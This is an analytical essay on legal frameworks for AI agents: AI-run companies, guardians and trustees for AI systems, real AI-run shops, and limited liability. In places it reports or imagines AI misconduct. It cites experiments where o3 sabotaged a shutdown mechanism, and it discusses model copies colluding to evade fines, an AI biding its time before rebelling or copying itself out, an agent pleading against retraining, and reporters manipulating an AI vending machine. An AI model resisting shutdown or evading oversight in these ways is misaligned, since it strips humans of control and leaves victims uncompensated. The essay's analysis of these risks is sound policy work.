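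Fines and lawsuits can deter an AI manager only if its goal requires resources for a long time. An agent that has to keep a warehouse stocked for years has plenty to lose, but one whose only aim is to get a load to Antwerp by Friday loses nothing if a lawsuit bankrupts the company the following spring. The same is true for any goal that a system can reach all at once and with few resources, such as publishing a stolen file. A manager can also stop responding to fines when the company is nearly broke, because there is little left to take.

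The A-corp must be the agent's main source of computing power. If Maria pays the bill from her own account, the agent keeps running whatever happens to the company's funds. Arbel and colleagues think a system that copied itself out of the company would struggle to buy computing power, since sellers prefer customers they can sue. That is plausible where most sellers check whether they could sue a customer, but the barrier would be weak while many will serve anyone with a working payment card.

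The most doubtful assumption is that the AI manager has a stake in the company's wealth, since Maria owns the company. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner whose aims differ from the AI system's might take all the assets as dividends and wind the company up. If Maria regularly emptied the company's account, a manager with goals of its own would gain little by avoiding fines, and might do better to spend the money before she withdrew it. They suggest that a sensible owner would pay the system a "salary" by letting it use some of the assets for its own ends. But Maria would have to be unable to take that share back, so she would no longer control that part of the property.

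If the manager's only goal is for Maria's company to prosper, this conflict disappears. The fine then works as it does in any company, by threatening something that both the owner and the manager want to protect. This removes much of the special argument for punishing AI systems separately from their owners.

### Copies that care about each other

If one developer's model managed 10,000 A-corps for 10,000 different owners, and each copy's goal were met when any other copy succeeded, fining one company would be like punishing Anna in her second arrangement with Betty. The copies could also give each other favourable deals, or move money to another company shortly before a judgment. LoPucki's objection that software can continue in other entities after a court has dealt with one of them therefore applies here too, even though every company has a human owner.

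Arbel and colleagues claim that their scheme would work whether or not AI systems care about their copies, as long as the copies are in the same A-corp. This condition would often fail, because copies of a popular model would be in many companies at once.

There is a little evidence on whether models treat their copies' survival as their own. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in their instructions that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. This is consistent with some models regarding a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves, but they may also have been reacting to the more dramatic wording.

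If regulators found such a pattern, they could fine every company that used the model, which might deter the copies but would make Maria pay for what a stranger's manager had done. They could instead fine only the company at fault, but the fine would have less effect. Restrictions on the developer might be fairer than either fine.

Bankruptcy is supposed to correct the mistakes that incentives don't prevent. It would remove companies whose managers gave control to the wrong AI systems, but only after the damage was done, and their creditors might go unpaid. It would also favor some companies that break the law. If mislabelling dangerous goods saves a company $8,000 a year and carries a one-in-ten annual chance of a $50,000 fine, the company gains $3,000 a year on average. It would tend to outlast an honest competitor unless regulators raised the fine or caught more offenders.

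### Anthropomorphism, betrayal and AI oligarchy

Arbel and colleagues raise and answer three objections to their proposal. One is that it treats software as if it had fears and desires. They reply that they use words like "want" only to describe behaviour. Even bacteria change direction when the balance of nutrients and toxins around them changes. A fine could work in a similar way if the system's behaviour shifts towards actions that leave the company with more resources. This is a good answer to the philosophical objection, and it makes the proposal depend entirely on how AI managers actually behave.

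Another worry is that a system might behave well until it has enough power to pursue harmful goals openly, and that an A-corp would help it gain that power by collecting money. Arbel and colleagues think such a system would seek resources even without an A-corp, where courts could not see them. In an A-corp, its wealth would be on record and open to confiscation. The prospect of steady, lawful gains would also make rebellion less attractive. Other A-corps that profited from trade would have reason to resist a rebel. Methods that AI managers developed for watching disloyal subordinates could help humans watch those managers.

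Visibility is the strongest of these points. The state can confiscate the money only while it remains the stronger party, but knowing where the money is still helps. The promise of lawful gains is less persuasive, because Maria can take them. Other companies could be expected to resist only if their managers had different goals from the rebel's, which is doubtful if they are all copies of one model.

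The last objection is that successful A-corps could end up controlling much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation will go to somebody in any case, quite possibly to the few companies that develop the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Voters could keep A-corps out of critical industries, or let them grow only as they built up a record of good conduct. All of this is possible while voters keep their political power, so the reply is less reassuring if AI-run companies use their wealth to influence politics, as ordinary companies already do.

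### From a voluntary registry to a legal duty

Arbel and colleagues would start with a voluntary registry. Lenders and long-term customers would have good reason to prefer a registered agent, because they could check its authority and sue its company. State registries could do this, although a federal one would be more uniform. Other countries could recognise American A-corps much as they recognise American corporations.

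They do not expect this to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle had no chance to check the AI's credentials. Some agents will lie about who they are. A money launderer and his customer may both prefer anonymity, and many respectable businesses would rather not ask questions that could lose them a sale.

The law should therefore eventually require AI agents to act through an A-corp whenever they do anything significant in public. Businesses would have to check the agents' credentials, and those that didn't might share liability for any resulting harm. A lighter version of the requirement would cover only areas such as finance, health care, driving and critical infrastructure. Arbel and colleagues also use the duty to check to answer LoPucki's warning that AI-run companies would register wherever the rules were weakest. Such companies would still need American customers and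 computing power, wherever they registered.

A general duty to register AI agents, combined with limited liability, would reduce what many of their users owe, even though the measure is meant to make the agents accountable. If the law made the paint maker put its freight agent in an A-corp, for example, the firm would no longer automatically owe the full $2 million for the fire. Legislators could avoid this by requiring every agent to register without letting registration alone limit anyone's liability.

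### A company inside a company

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) relies more on human control. Brensing begins with the moral claims that AI systems might have, which Arbel and colleagues set aside. Nobody can tell whether an advanced system has experiences. He argues that wrongly treating it as a mere thing could cause severe and irreversible harm, while wrongly giving it some legal standing would mostly cost money. He concludes that the law should give such systems a limited role that it can later withdraw.

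Brensing's structure has two companies. An AI system runs the operating company, which makes contracts, owns assets and sells services. A holding company, controlled by a human with fiduciary duties, owns the operating company and acts as its director. The holding company can veto decisions and shut the AI system down. Brensing chose countries such as Cyprus and Malta partly because they let one company be the director of another. A pilot in Cyprus is under development.

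The operating company's articles would bar it from some activities, such as weapons development. It would publish quarterly reports and have an outside audit every year. Half its net profit would pay for research, legal initiatives and political advocacy on AI governance and the possible recognition of artificial entities. The company would keep the other half for stability and "capability expansion", which means making the AI system more capable.

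Some events would suspend the system's autonomy at once, including a breach of criminal law, a serious security failure or a systematic departure from the company's purpose. Others, such as a persistent failure to earn enough, would lead to an investigation. If the experiment ended, the holding company would take over, disclose what had happened and distribute the remaining assets in line with the stated purpose.

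| | Algorithmic corporation | Brensing's two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the owner? | One or more registered humans | A holding company that a human controls |
| Who runs the business? | AI managers with a digital key | An AI system, with the holding company as director |
| What restrains the AI system? | The risk of losing the company's resources | A veto, a shutdown power and a fixed purpose |
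| Where do profits go? | To the owner, or back into the business | Half to research and advocacy, half back into the business |
| Who pays for harm? | The company, and the owner in exceptional cases | The operating company, and in some cases the holding company |

Brensing's entry in the last row is less certain than his description suggests. He gives the holding company "ultimate legal liability", but limited liability would normally protect it. Victims would need a guarantee from the holding company or proof that it had broken a duty of its own. Elsewhere he relies on the courts' power to look behind a company when someone abuses the corporate form, which would help in far fewer cases. Even if the victims succeeded, the holding company might have little money to pay them.

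The purpose clause has a similar weakness. Shareholders can usually change a company's articles, and the holding company is the only shareholder. Brensing requires a public justification, consultation and outside review before any change, but he expects the main deterrent against ignoring these steps to be reputational damage. An outside body with the right to sue would be a stronger safeguard.

The problem with Maria's A-corp is that its owner is tempted to strip the company. The profit rule removes that temptation, but it also gives the owner no financial reason to supervise. And a company run by an AI system would be paying to campaign for the legal recognition of AI systems, even if the human in charge had come to regret the experiment.

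Brensing also expects the EU's AI Act to class the operating company's system as high-risk because it makes decisions autonomously. But a system that only booked lorries would probably fall outside that class, like the paint maker's agent, so the human oversight rules he counts on would not apply to it.

### What happened when AI systems ran real shops

Andon Labs, a human-run start-up that tests AI agents, owns Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by the AI agent Luna. The company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, set the opening hours and interviewed job applicants by phone. Fortune (2026) says the company's shops have a lead agent with subordinate agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. This structure is close to the hierarchy that Arbel and colleagues imagine.

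The shop opened on 1 April 2026, according to Pirate Wires. Thirteen days later, a post in the AI manager's voice, *On Running a Real Business*, described growing revenue, consignment deals with artists and a new book club. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop had still not made a profit by mid-August. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited an SFGATE report of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

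The owners' best-documented intervention concerns an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) explains that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs formally employs all the staff, with guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI system's judgement alone.

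Luna hired people and spent much of the budget without a human prompt, so The Next Web goes too far in concluding that every important decision so far has followed one. In this case, though, the owners noticed the problem, prompted the decision and took legal responsibility for it. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner.

Other incidents show how an AI manager can waste money or bring the business to a halt. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. In June, two visiting doctors tried to buy a pair of mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash or a card because nobody had authorised it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. An A-corp would be especially exposed to such stoppages if only its AI manager could issue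 the permissions that everyone else needed, so its owner would want another way to grant them in an emergency.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, with an agent called Mona in charge. Mona had some commercial success at first. A customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Revenue in the first fourteen days was just over $4,000. If that figure includes both deals, they made up nearly a third of it.

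The café's purchasing was less successful. In the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) also quotes the company as saying that Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported in May that sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the rest had gone on one-off setup costs.

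In November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that on many days running the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in. A manager that had to pay for its own computing power out of sales would have had to use less of it or close the café. The café has stayed open, presumably because Andon Labs has kept paying. The trial therefore could not test whether an AI manager becomes more careful when its own ability to run is at stake.

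These are small trials by a company that benefits from the publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to promote the start-up behind it. Andon Labs did not expect the shop to make much money, and it looks for failures as part of its work. The losses are weak evidence about how a carefully chosen business would do, particularly one run by a newer model than the Claude Sonnet 4.6 that Luna was using in August.

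An earlier series of trials suggests that some of these faults can be fixed. In Project Vend, Andon Labs and the AI developer Anthropic put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic found that Claudius was good at finding unusual products, such as a brand of Dutch chocolate milk. But it lost money, partly because staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes below cost. In the second phase, Claudius ran on a better model and had tools for tracking customers and stock, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared.

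Its judgement of people improved less. Anthropic still found it naive about contracts, security threats and imposters. In a separate trial at the Wall Street Journal in December 2025, reporters manipulated an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. If the manager of an A-corp were as easy to persuade, an imposter could talk it into signing over the company's assets, and the signature would be valid. Maria could get the assets back only if the ordinary law of fraud let a court disregard the signature.

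## When would a guardian or trustee serve better than an owner?

Maria could empty her AI-run freight company's bank account because she owned the company, whereas a guardian would have to use the system's money for the system's benefit. Guardianship is therefore attractive where nobody ought to profit from an AI system, perhaps because it looks after a community's records or may have moral claims of its own. For an ordinary business, an owner is usually better. A guardian has no stake to lose, so she has less reason to be careful, and people harmed by the system have fewer sources of compensation.

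### What loyalty changes

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI developer Google DeepMind, treats owners and guardians as fundamentally different. In its account, an owner can usually transfer, modify or destroy the AI system at will, whereas a guardian owes a fiduciary duty to a ward, manages the ward's affairs and deals with the legal system for it. An AI system with a guardian becomes a limited kind of person instead of remaining property.

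The table applies this contrast to the freight agent, on the assumption that ordinary fiduciary rules apply.

| | An owner | A guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | May keep them | Must save or spend them for the agent, apart from an agreed fee |
| Contracts | May have the agent favour the owner's other businesses | Must seek good terms for the agent, and stay out of deals in which she has a stake |
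| Code | May retrain, copy or delete it | May change it only for a reason that her duty allows, such as repairing a fault |
| Sale | May sell the agent | May not sell the agent |

The row on code leaves out a difficulty, which is that retraining an AI system could amount to either teaching it or replacing it. A child's guardian chooses schools and consents to operations, but cannot exchange the child for another. A guardian who corrects an AI agent's list of dangerous goods has taught it something, but if she replaces its weights with those of a newer model, her original ward may no longer exist. A statute would have to specify how much she may change.

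Leibo and colleagues compare a guardian to a corporation's board because directors owe their duty to the corporation. The two roles are more alike in their daily work than in their purpose. Shareholders elect the board and expect it to make money for them, but a guardian doesn't answer to anyone with a claim to the profits.

A trustee can produce a similar result without creating a new kind of legal person, because a trustee, unlike a guardian, owns the property she manages. Existing law would let her hold the freight agent's software and bank account, within its limits on purpose trusts. She would sign the contracts herself and owe her duties to the trust's purpose, not to the agent.

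Leibo and colleagues doubt that either an owner or a guardian would close the gap in accountability. They argue that both could deny having controlled or foreseen the decision that caused the harm, and that nobody could sue the AI system because it is not a person. The last point is true of an owned system, but they describe a ward as a limited person, so the victims of the fire could sue it, though only for the assets it holds.

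### New Zealand's guardians for a river

In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, after more than a century of struggle by Māori tribes, or iwi. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* gives this person, called Te Awa Tupua, all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. An office called Te Pou Tupua must exercise them in the river's name.

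Two people hold the office. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, the Minister for the Environment nominates the other on behalf of the Crown (the state), and the nominators jointly appoint both for three years. According to Waatea News' *Turia appointed human face of Whanganui River* (2017), the first two were Dame Tariana Turia, a former member of Parliament, and Turama Hawira, an educator. The guardians must act in the river's interests and follow four values set out in the Act, one of which is that the river is the source of spiritual and physical sustenance. The Whanganui Chronicle described the office as representing neither the Crown nor the iwi.

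The river's guardians have narrower powers than you might expect from the term "legal person". They act as landowner for much of the riverbed that the Crown used to own. They may grant leases of less than 35 years, but may not sell, give away or mortgage the land. Other people do not need the guardians' consent to use the water, and existing private property rights continue.

The Act also protects the river from a guardian who consents too readily. Normally, the authority deciding on a project can disregard its effects on an affected party who has consented to it. If the river's guardians consent, the authority must still consider the effects on the river. A similar rule for AI systems would stop a regulator from treating a guardian's approval as proof that a plan was safe.

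A NZ$30 million fund supports the river's health and well-being. The guardians must award the Crown's contribution through a competitive process, but may use the income from it to pay for their own work. The Auditor-General audits the office, whose annual report goes to Parliament.

Both nominators must agree to remove a guardian, so either can keep an unsatisfactory one in place until the term ends. She could stay even longer, because since 2022 a guardian whose term has expired remains in office until someone reappoints or replaces her.

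The liability rules are less reassuring as a model for AI. Guardians who act in good faith are not personally liable. If the guardians' office cannot meet a liability connected with the former Crown riverbed, it must notify ministers and the trust that represents the Whanganui iwi, but they do not have to help. This is reasonable for a riverbed, particularly as the Crown kept the liability for old contamination. But an AI freight agent could cause $2 million of damage in an afternoon, and under the same rules compensation would depend too much on a minister's goodwill.

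### Indian law and the manager who fails the deity

In India a Hindu deity can be a juristic person and own land, which a manager called a shebait administers. Indian courts have had far more experience with bad guardians of deities than New Zealand has had with bad guardians of its river. *Shebait/Archak Duty bound To Protect Temple Property* (Kini, 2019) reports a Supreme Court ruling that the manager must act "solely for the idol's benefit" and may not take temple property for himself.

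The same year, the court decided the long dispute between Hindus and Muslims over a site at Ayodhya. One of the Hindu parties, the Nirmohi Akhara, had claimed to be the deity's manager. The Supreme Court of India (2019) held that even if this claim succeeded, it could not give the Akhara a share of the land, because the Akhara had claimed to manage the property, not to own it.

The manager's office can look like property, however. It passes by inheritance, and the Supreme Court of India, in *Shambhu Charan Shukla vs. Thakur Ladli Radha Chandra Bmadan Gopalji Maharaj*, accepted that a manager had left it to someone in a will. But a priest who conducts the worship does not become the manager, however long he serves, as The Hindu reported from the Ayodhya judgment. The rule for priests would suit AI systems better than the rule of inheritance. An engineer who had run the freight agent for ten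 years would not become its guardian by default, and a guardian's relatives should not inherit the role.

The most useful part of Indian law concerns managers who betray the deity. Normally only the manager can sue on the deity's behalf. In a case about property that a manager had transferred, the Supreme Court of India (1967) compared the deity to a minor and held that a worshipper could represent it if its manager abandoned it. The court reasoned that a manager will seldom admit his own default and sue to recover what he transferred. The Ayodhya judgment kept this exception. According to the International Business Times, anyone with an interest in the endowment may sue if the manager is negligent or hostile, and the court must decide any dispute about that person's good faith.

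Worshippers can also ask a court to remove a manager, but the terms on which the temple was founded may be hard to prove. In Indore, members of a community sued to remove a man who they said had claimed their temple as his own. The Madhya Pradesh High Court (1968) recorded on appeal that a civil judge had dismissed the suit, mainly because the details of the temple's foundation were unclear. An AI system's guardian would need a written purpose on a public register, so that a court could tell when she had departed from it.

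| | Whanganui River | Hindu deity |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the guardian? | The iwi and a minister, jointly | The founder at first, then often inheritance or a will; a statute for some large temples |
| Who pays? | The river's fund, with fees set by the nominators | Usually the deity's own property |
| Who reviews the guardian's work? | The Auditor-General and Parliament | A court, if someone applies, or a public authority |
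| Who can remove the guardian? | The two nominators, if they agree | A court |

### How an AI ward differs from a river

A river or an idol cannot sign a contract or conceal one. Human beings make all the decisions, and the guardian has to work out what would be good for a ward that cannot speak. The freight agent would make its own decisions, perhaps thousands a day, and its guardian would have to find the few that mattered. The legal models for rivers and idols are therefore more useful for working out how to hold a ward's property than how to restrain the ward.

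A teenager with a business is a closer comparison in this respect, because she acts for herself and her guardian can overrule her. But unlike her, an AI agent can have many copies, and its developer designed its wishes and can change what it asks for.

When a ward disagrees with its guardian, the guardian has to decide how much weight to give the objection. Leibo and colleagues point out that developers choose how human an AI system seems, and have commercial reasons to make it seem more human. They warn that a system can be designed to appear dependent or vulnerable. If the freight agent pleads with its guardian not to retrain it, the plea could reflect a real interest, an imitation of human writing, or a developer's wish to keep a customer on an expensive model. A sensible rule would require the guardian to record the objection and respond to it, but would not make it binding.

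### Whose interests would the guardian serve?

A guardian's duty could be to the AI system itself, to a stated purpose or to the public. Suppose the system books freight, and a developer releases a new one that would do it better at half the cost. If the guardian serves the current system, she might have to keep it running. If she serves the purpose of moving freight cheaply and safely, she should replace it. If she serves the public, she should choose whichever system is less likely to cause a fire, even if it costs more.

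A duty to the purpose is the easiest to enforce, because an auditor can compare the guardian's spending with it. A duty to the system is the hardest, because nobody can yet establish what is good for an AI system, so a careless or dishonest guardian could defend almost any decision. A guardian whose only duty was to the public would in effect be a regulator, and if the law had recognised the system because of its moral claims, nobody would be left to represent the system's interests.

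Even a duty that names the ward may benefit somebody else. Singh (2025), in *Juristic Personhood and Property*, argues that giving personhood to an idol amounts to giving rights to the community behind it. That may be harmless when the community is arguing with its own temple manager, but more serious when two communities want the same land. At Ayodhya, some Hindu parties argued that the whole site was a juristic person. Prakash reported that the court rejected this argument because legal personality must not become a "Trojan horse" that extinguishes everyone else's claims to the property. A developer that spoke for an AI ward might similarly be tempted to use the ward's rights against competitors.

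Sometimes the reason to protect an AI system is a community's interest in keeping it. Leibo and colleagues imagine a "digital elder", an AI system that has kept a small community's history and language for generations and advised its leaders. The community might want to protect it from deletion whether or not it could feel anything, because losing it would cut people off from their past. This is the AI case most like the Whanganui River. An owner would be a poor choice here because an heir or a creditor could sell the elder to a stranger, which a trustee or guardian with a duty to preserve it could not do.

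When the law treats an AI system as a person for convenience, its guardian or trustee should have a duty to carry out a written purpose, with fixed obligations to outsiders. A duty to the system itself makes sense only if the system may have interests of its own.

### When nobody could own the system

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argue that such interests would require a different kind of personhood. They distinguish fictional personhood from legal identity. Fictional personhood is their term for the status of juristic persons such as companies, which rely on existing people to act for them. The law can change or end this status. Legal identity, a term from United Nations practice, is the recognition of an individual who exists independently of the law, as when a state registers a birth. It brings rights that a government may not simply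 withdraw, including freedom from slavery.

On one view, the legal person is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, while the river itself remains a thing. If a legislature copied this arrangement for an AI system, the system would remain a thing too. Its guardians might have to listen to its requests, but it would have no rights of its own.

The wording of the New Zealand Act fits this reading awkwardly, because the Act defines Te Awa Tupua as the river itself, with "all its physical and metaphysical elements". The way the Act operates supports the reading better, because people make every decision and Parliament can rewrite the terms.

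Under fictional personhood, somebody can still own the AI system. The owner might be the legal person for which the guardian acts, or the developer might keep the weights and license them. Ownership would have to end if the system had legal identity, because owning it would then be slavery.

Alexander and colleagues expect the pressure for legal identity to come from people who want to marry a companion robot, leave it money or set it free. Company law is poorly suited to these requests because people do not marry companies, and freedom would be of little value to a robot if a legislature could revoke it the next year. Alexander and colleagues would limit legal identity to hypothetical systems that are much more human-like and clearly individual, and would let courts and legislatures set the tests. They think the systems of 2025 should remain objects.

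They argue from the need to keep the law coherent and deliberately avoid relying on the claim that AI systems have moral status, which weakens their argument. A legislature could keep family law just as coherent by refusing to let anyone marry a robot, and an owner's affection for a machine does not show that owning it is wrong. A stronger reason to forbid ownership is that it might harm the system, but that reason depends on evidence about the system's interests, which is lacking.

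An AI system with legal identity could still have a guardian, as a child does. But the guardian would have to consider whether the system had become able to make more of its own decisions, which a river's guardian never has to do. The system's rights against shutdown would need separate rules.

### A conflicted guardian, a harmful request and an empty office

The developer is the obvious first choice as guardian because it understands the system best, but its interests are also the most likely to conflict with the ward's. Suppose the developer raises the freight agent's annual fee for the model from $150,000 to $350,000. The agent earns $400,000, so it can afford to pay. A loyal guardian would still look for another supplier, but a developer acting as guardian would be on both sides of the negotiation.

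If a defect in the model had caused the fire, the agent might also have a claim against the developer, which only the developer, as guardian, could bring. Indian law faces the same problem when a temple's manager will not sue over his own default. Fiduciary law often lets a beneficiary consent to a conflict of interest, but the agent's consent would mean little if the developer had trained the agent to give it. A legislature that allowed developers to be guardians would at least have to let others sue for the ward, as worshippers can for a temple. For the freight agent, those others might be its customers and unpaid creditors.

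Suppose an AI freight agent wants to do something harmful, such as fixing prices with its rivals to earn another $60,000 a year. Its independent guardian must refuse, because her loyalty to her ward does not permit her to break the law for it.

A lawful request is harder to handle. The agent wants to spend its whole $300,000 reserve on computing power so that it can take on more customers. This might well be good for the agent, and a guardian who owed loyalty only to the agent could properly agree. The victims of the next fire would then get nothing. An owner might make the same decision, but the law can require an owner to put in more money, which it can hardly expect of a guardian who receives no profits. The statute would have to require a minimum reserve or insurance, and forbid the guardian to waive that requirement. It should also require her to report serious dangers to the authorities,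 because she might otherwise think that loyalty to the agent required secrecy.

Finally, an individual guardian may die or her firm may close, leaving the system without a guardian. New Zealand reduces this risk by giving the duties to an office with two holders. If one leaves, the nominators must appoint a replacement as soon as is reasonably practicable, and in exceptional circumstances the other may act alone in the meantime. This works because the nominators, the iwi and the Crown, will still exist to make the appointment, but a start-up that nominates its product's guardian may have closed by the time a replacement is needed.

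As a fallback, Leibo and colleagues would let courts act directly against the AI system. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a judgment if the owners do not appear. They take this to mean that the law treats the ship as a person. Alexander and colleagues disagree and see such cases as a way to reach absent owners through their property. They cite an 1828 American case brought against 422 casks of wine, even though nobody thought the casks were persons.

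Victims can be paid on either view, as long as a court can freeze the system's bank account without waiting for a new guardian. The comparison with a ship works poorly after that, because a court can sell an arrested ship to a new owner but could not sell a system that had legal identity. It would have to find the system another guardian.

### Who should hold the office?

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main drawback |
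|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the system and can repair it | Sells services to the ward and may be to blame for its faults |
| An independent trustee | Has no interest in the developer's sales | Needs technical help and a reliable fee |
| A public agency | Will outlast any one official | May also have to regulate or punish the ward |
| A court | Can remove a guardian and hear rival claims | Acts slowly, and usually only when someone applies |

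A court would be a poor daily guardian for an AI system because litigation can last decades. Verdictum (2026) reports a February 2026 order in a case that began with a 1986 suit and depended partly on whether a temple's manager was its owner or merely the deity's servant. An AI agent could make millions of decisions while waiting for a ruling like that. A court is better suited to appointing a temporary guardian, reviewing accounts and removing someone who has breached their duty.

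Public bodies can manage a ward's property for long periods. Boards set up under state laws run some of India's largest temples, including Tirupati, according to a court document published by LiveLaw. A public agency would be a natural guardian for a public archive or a digital elder, but an awkward one for the freight agent, because the state might have to both defend the agent's earnings and fine it. If the state took on both roles, it would need to assign them to separate agencies.

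For most commercial systems, the best candidate is an independent trustee who serves a fixed term, while a contract requires the developer to provide information and repairs. New Zealand's double nomination could be adapted so that a public body nominates one guardian and the people who rely on the system nominate another. Letting a court remove either guardian would be better than requiring both nominators to agree.

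A guardian's pay should be planned as carefully as her appointment. If she received a share of the agent's earnings, she would profit from successful risks as an owner does, but without having her own money at stake. A fixed fee avoids this, but she would receive it even if she did very little, so somebody would have to audit her work. An agent that earns $400,000 a year could afford a $40,000 fee, but one that loses money could not, even though it might need a guardian more. The law would have to specify in advance whether the public would pay for that agent's guardian or the agent would have to stop trading.

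## Does limited liability remove the owner's reason to supervise?

Limited liability weakens an owner's reason to supervise an AI system but does not remove it. Unlike a guardian, an owner loses money when the system does harm, but limited liability caps that loss at what she has put into the company. Supervision is therefore worth less to her than to the people who might get hurt, and the difference grows as the company's funds shrink. AI worsens this old problem in company law because an owner can set up AI-run companies very cheaply, and thousands of these companies may run on the same model.

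### What the owner stands to lose

Suppose Maria's AI-run freight company has $1 million in capital and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a fire that does $10 million in damage. The expected harm, which is the average over many such years, is $100,000 a year. Maria could remove this risk by spending $50,000 a year on a dangerous-goods specialist to check every hazardous load.

If Maria had to pay for the whole fire, she would hire the specialist, who costs $50,000, because her expected loss would be $100,000. With limited liability she can lose only the company's $1 million, so her expected loss is $10,000. She therefore saves $40,000 a year by not hiring the specialist, and other people bear an expected loss of $90,000.

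The threat of damages deters people only up to the value of what a court can take from them. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, compares it to telling a ten-year-old that a mistake will cost $10 million, which may work no better than telling him it will cost $10,000.

Even supporters of limited liability accept that it reduces monitoring. Arbel and colleagues, who want it for their algorithmic corporations, cite a classic article on why investors with limited liability "spend less to protect their positions". This is often an advantage, because it lets people hold shares in companies they never inspect. But Maria may be the only human in her company, whereas an ordinary company also has managers and staff who can lose their jobs or go to prison.

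The sum leaves out some of her motives. She may care about the lorry drivers, and she probably wants to keep a profitable business and a good name. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a summary of studies in which the risk to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it could lose in court. Reputation restrains an owner less if she can close one company and open another the same day. Leibo and colleagues compare such a "phoenix company" to an AI agent that copies itself to escape a sanction.

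### Ten companies instead of one

Maria can reduce her expected loss further by dividing the business. Suppose she sets up ten companies, each with a tenth of the work, $100,000 in capital and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing the fire. The public faces the same risk as before, but a fire now costs Maria only one company's capital. Her expected loss falls from $10,000 to $1,000.

Businesses have done this without AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian was hit by a New York taxi that belonged to one of ten companies with the same shareholder. Each company had two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. New York's highest court would not let the pedestrian pursue the shareholder on the facts he had alleged, though it accepted that the larger business might be liable if the ten companies were really one.

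In *Personhood for AI Entities* (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats personhood as a grant of a separate fund and limited liability. He asks when it is compatible with efficient care, which means taking every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. His answer depends on three features that distinguish AI entities from ordinary firms.

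First, owners can create these entities at almost no cost. They can therefore split their activity among enough entities that a capital requirement for each has little effect, and this doesn't take an extreme number. If Maria had five companies instead of ten, her expected loss would be $2,000, so she would still keep most of the benefit of splitting.

This result depends on how the capital rule works and how much each company costs. If the law required $1 million in every company, whatever its size, Maria would have to tie up $10 million for ten companies, and a fire would again cost her $1 million. At $1,000 per company, the annual tax in Delaware's draft would cost her $9,000 a year for nine extra companies, which is exactly what she saves by splitting. But an owner with a hundred times as much capital would hardly notice the tax.

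### The same fault in every company

Zucca's second feature is that many entities run on one underlying model, so one defect can cause harm across all of them at once. Suppose the model misreads a shipping code for flammable goods, and each of Maria's ten companies causes a $1 million fire in the same week. She loses all ten companies and the $1 million they hold in total, so splitting the business does not reduce her loss from this sort of accident.

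Now suppose ten strangers own the ten companies. Each has only $100,000 at stake, and none can repair the model. The developer can, but according to Zucca it pays for only a small fraction of the harm under current liability rules.

Zucca compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. A lender that has sold all the risk has little reason to check whether borrowers can repay, so regulators make lenders keep at least 5 per cent of it. In his comparison, the developer is the lender. The victims are like investors who take losses only after other people's money has run out, except that the victims never chose the investment and cannot price it.

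In the example, the ten companies can pay $1 million of the $10 million damage. If the developer had to cover 5 per cent of the rest, it would owe $450,000. Since the defect has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, the developer's expected loss is $4,500, while the expected unpaid harm is $90,000. Both figures would be proportionally larger for a developer with thousands of customers, but it would still skip any safety work that cost more than a twentieth of the unpaid harm it prevented.

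Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, it should bear the full harm that the model's defects cause. The reason is presumably that customers will pay more for a safer model to protect their own capital, but only if they can tell that it is safer.

The remaining feature concerns capital rules that aim to keep a firm solvent. As LSE's *How AI challenges prudential regulation* explains, insurers under the EU's Solvency II rules must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5 per cent of outcomes over a year. Zucca objects that this can leave the prevention of rare, shared failures almost entirely unrewarded. If a company's only risk were a defect with a 0.4 per cent annual chance of causing harm, it would need no capital for that defect, however great the damage,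 because the chance is below 0.5 per cent. Fixing the defect would therefore not reduce the company's capital requirement.

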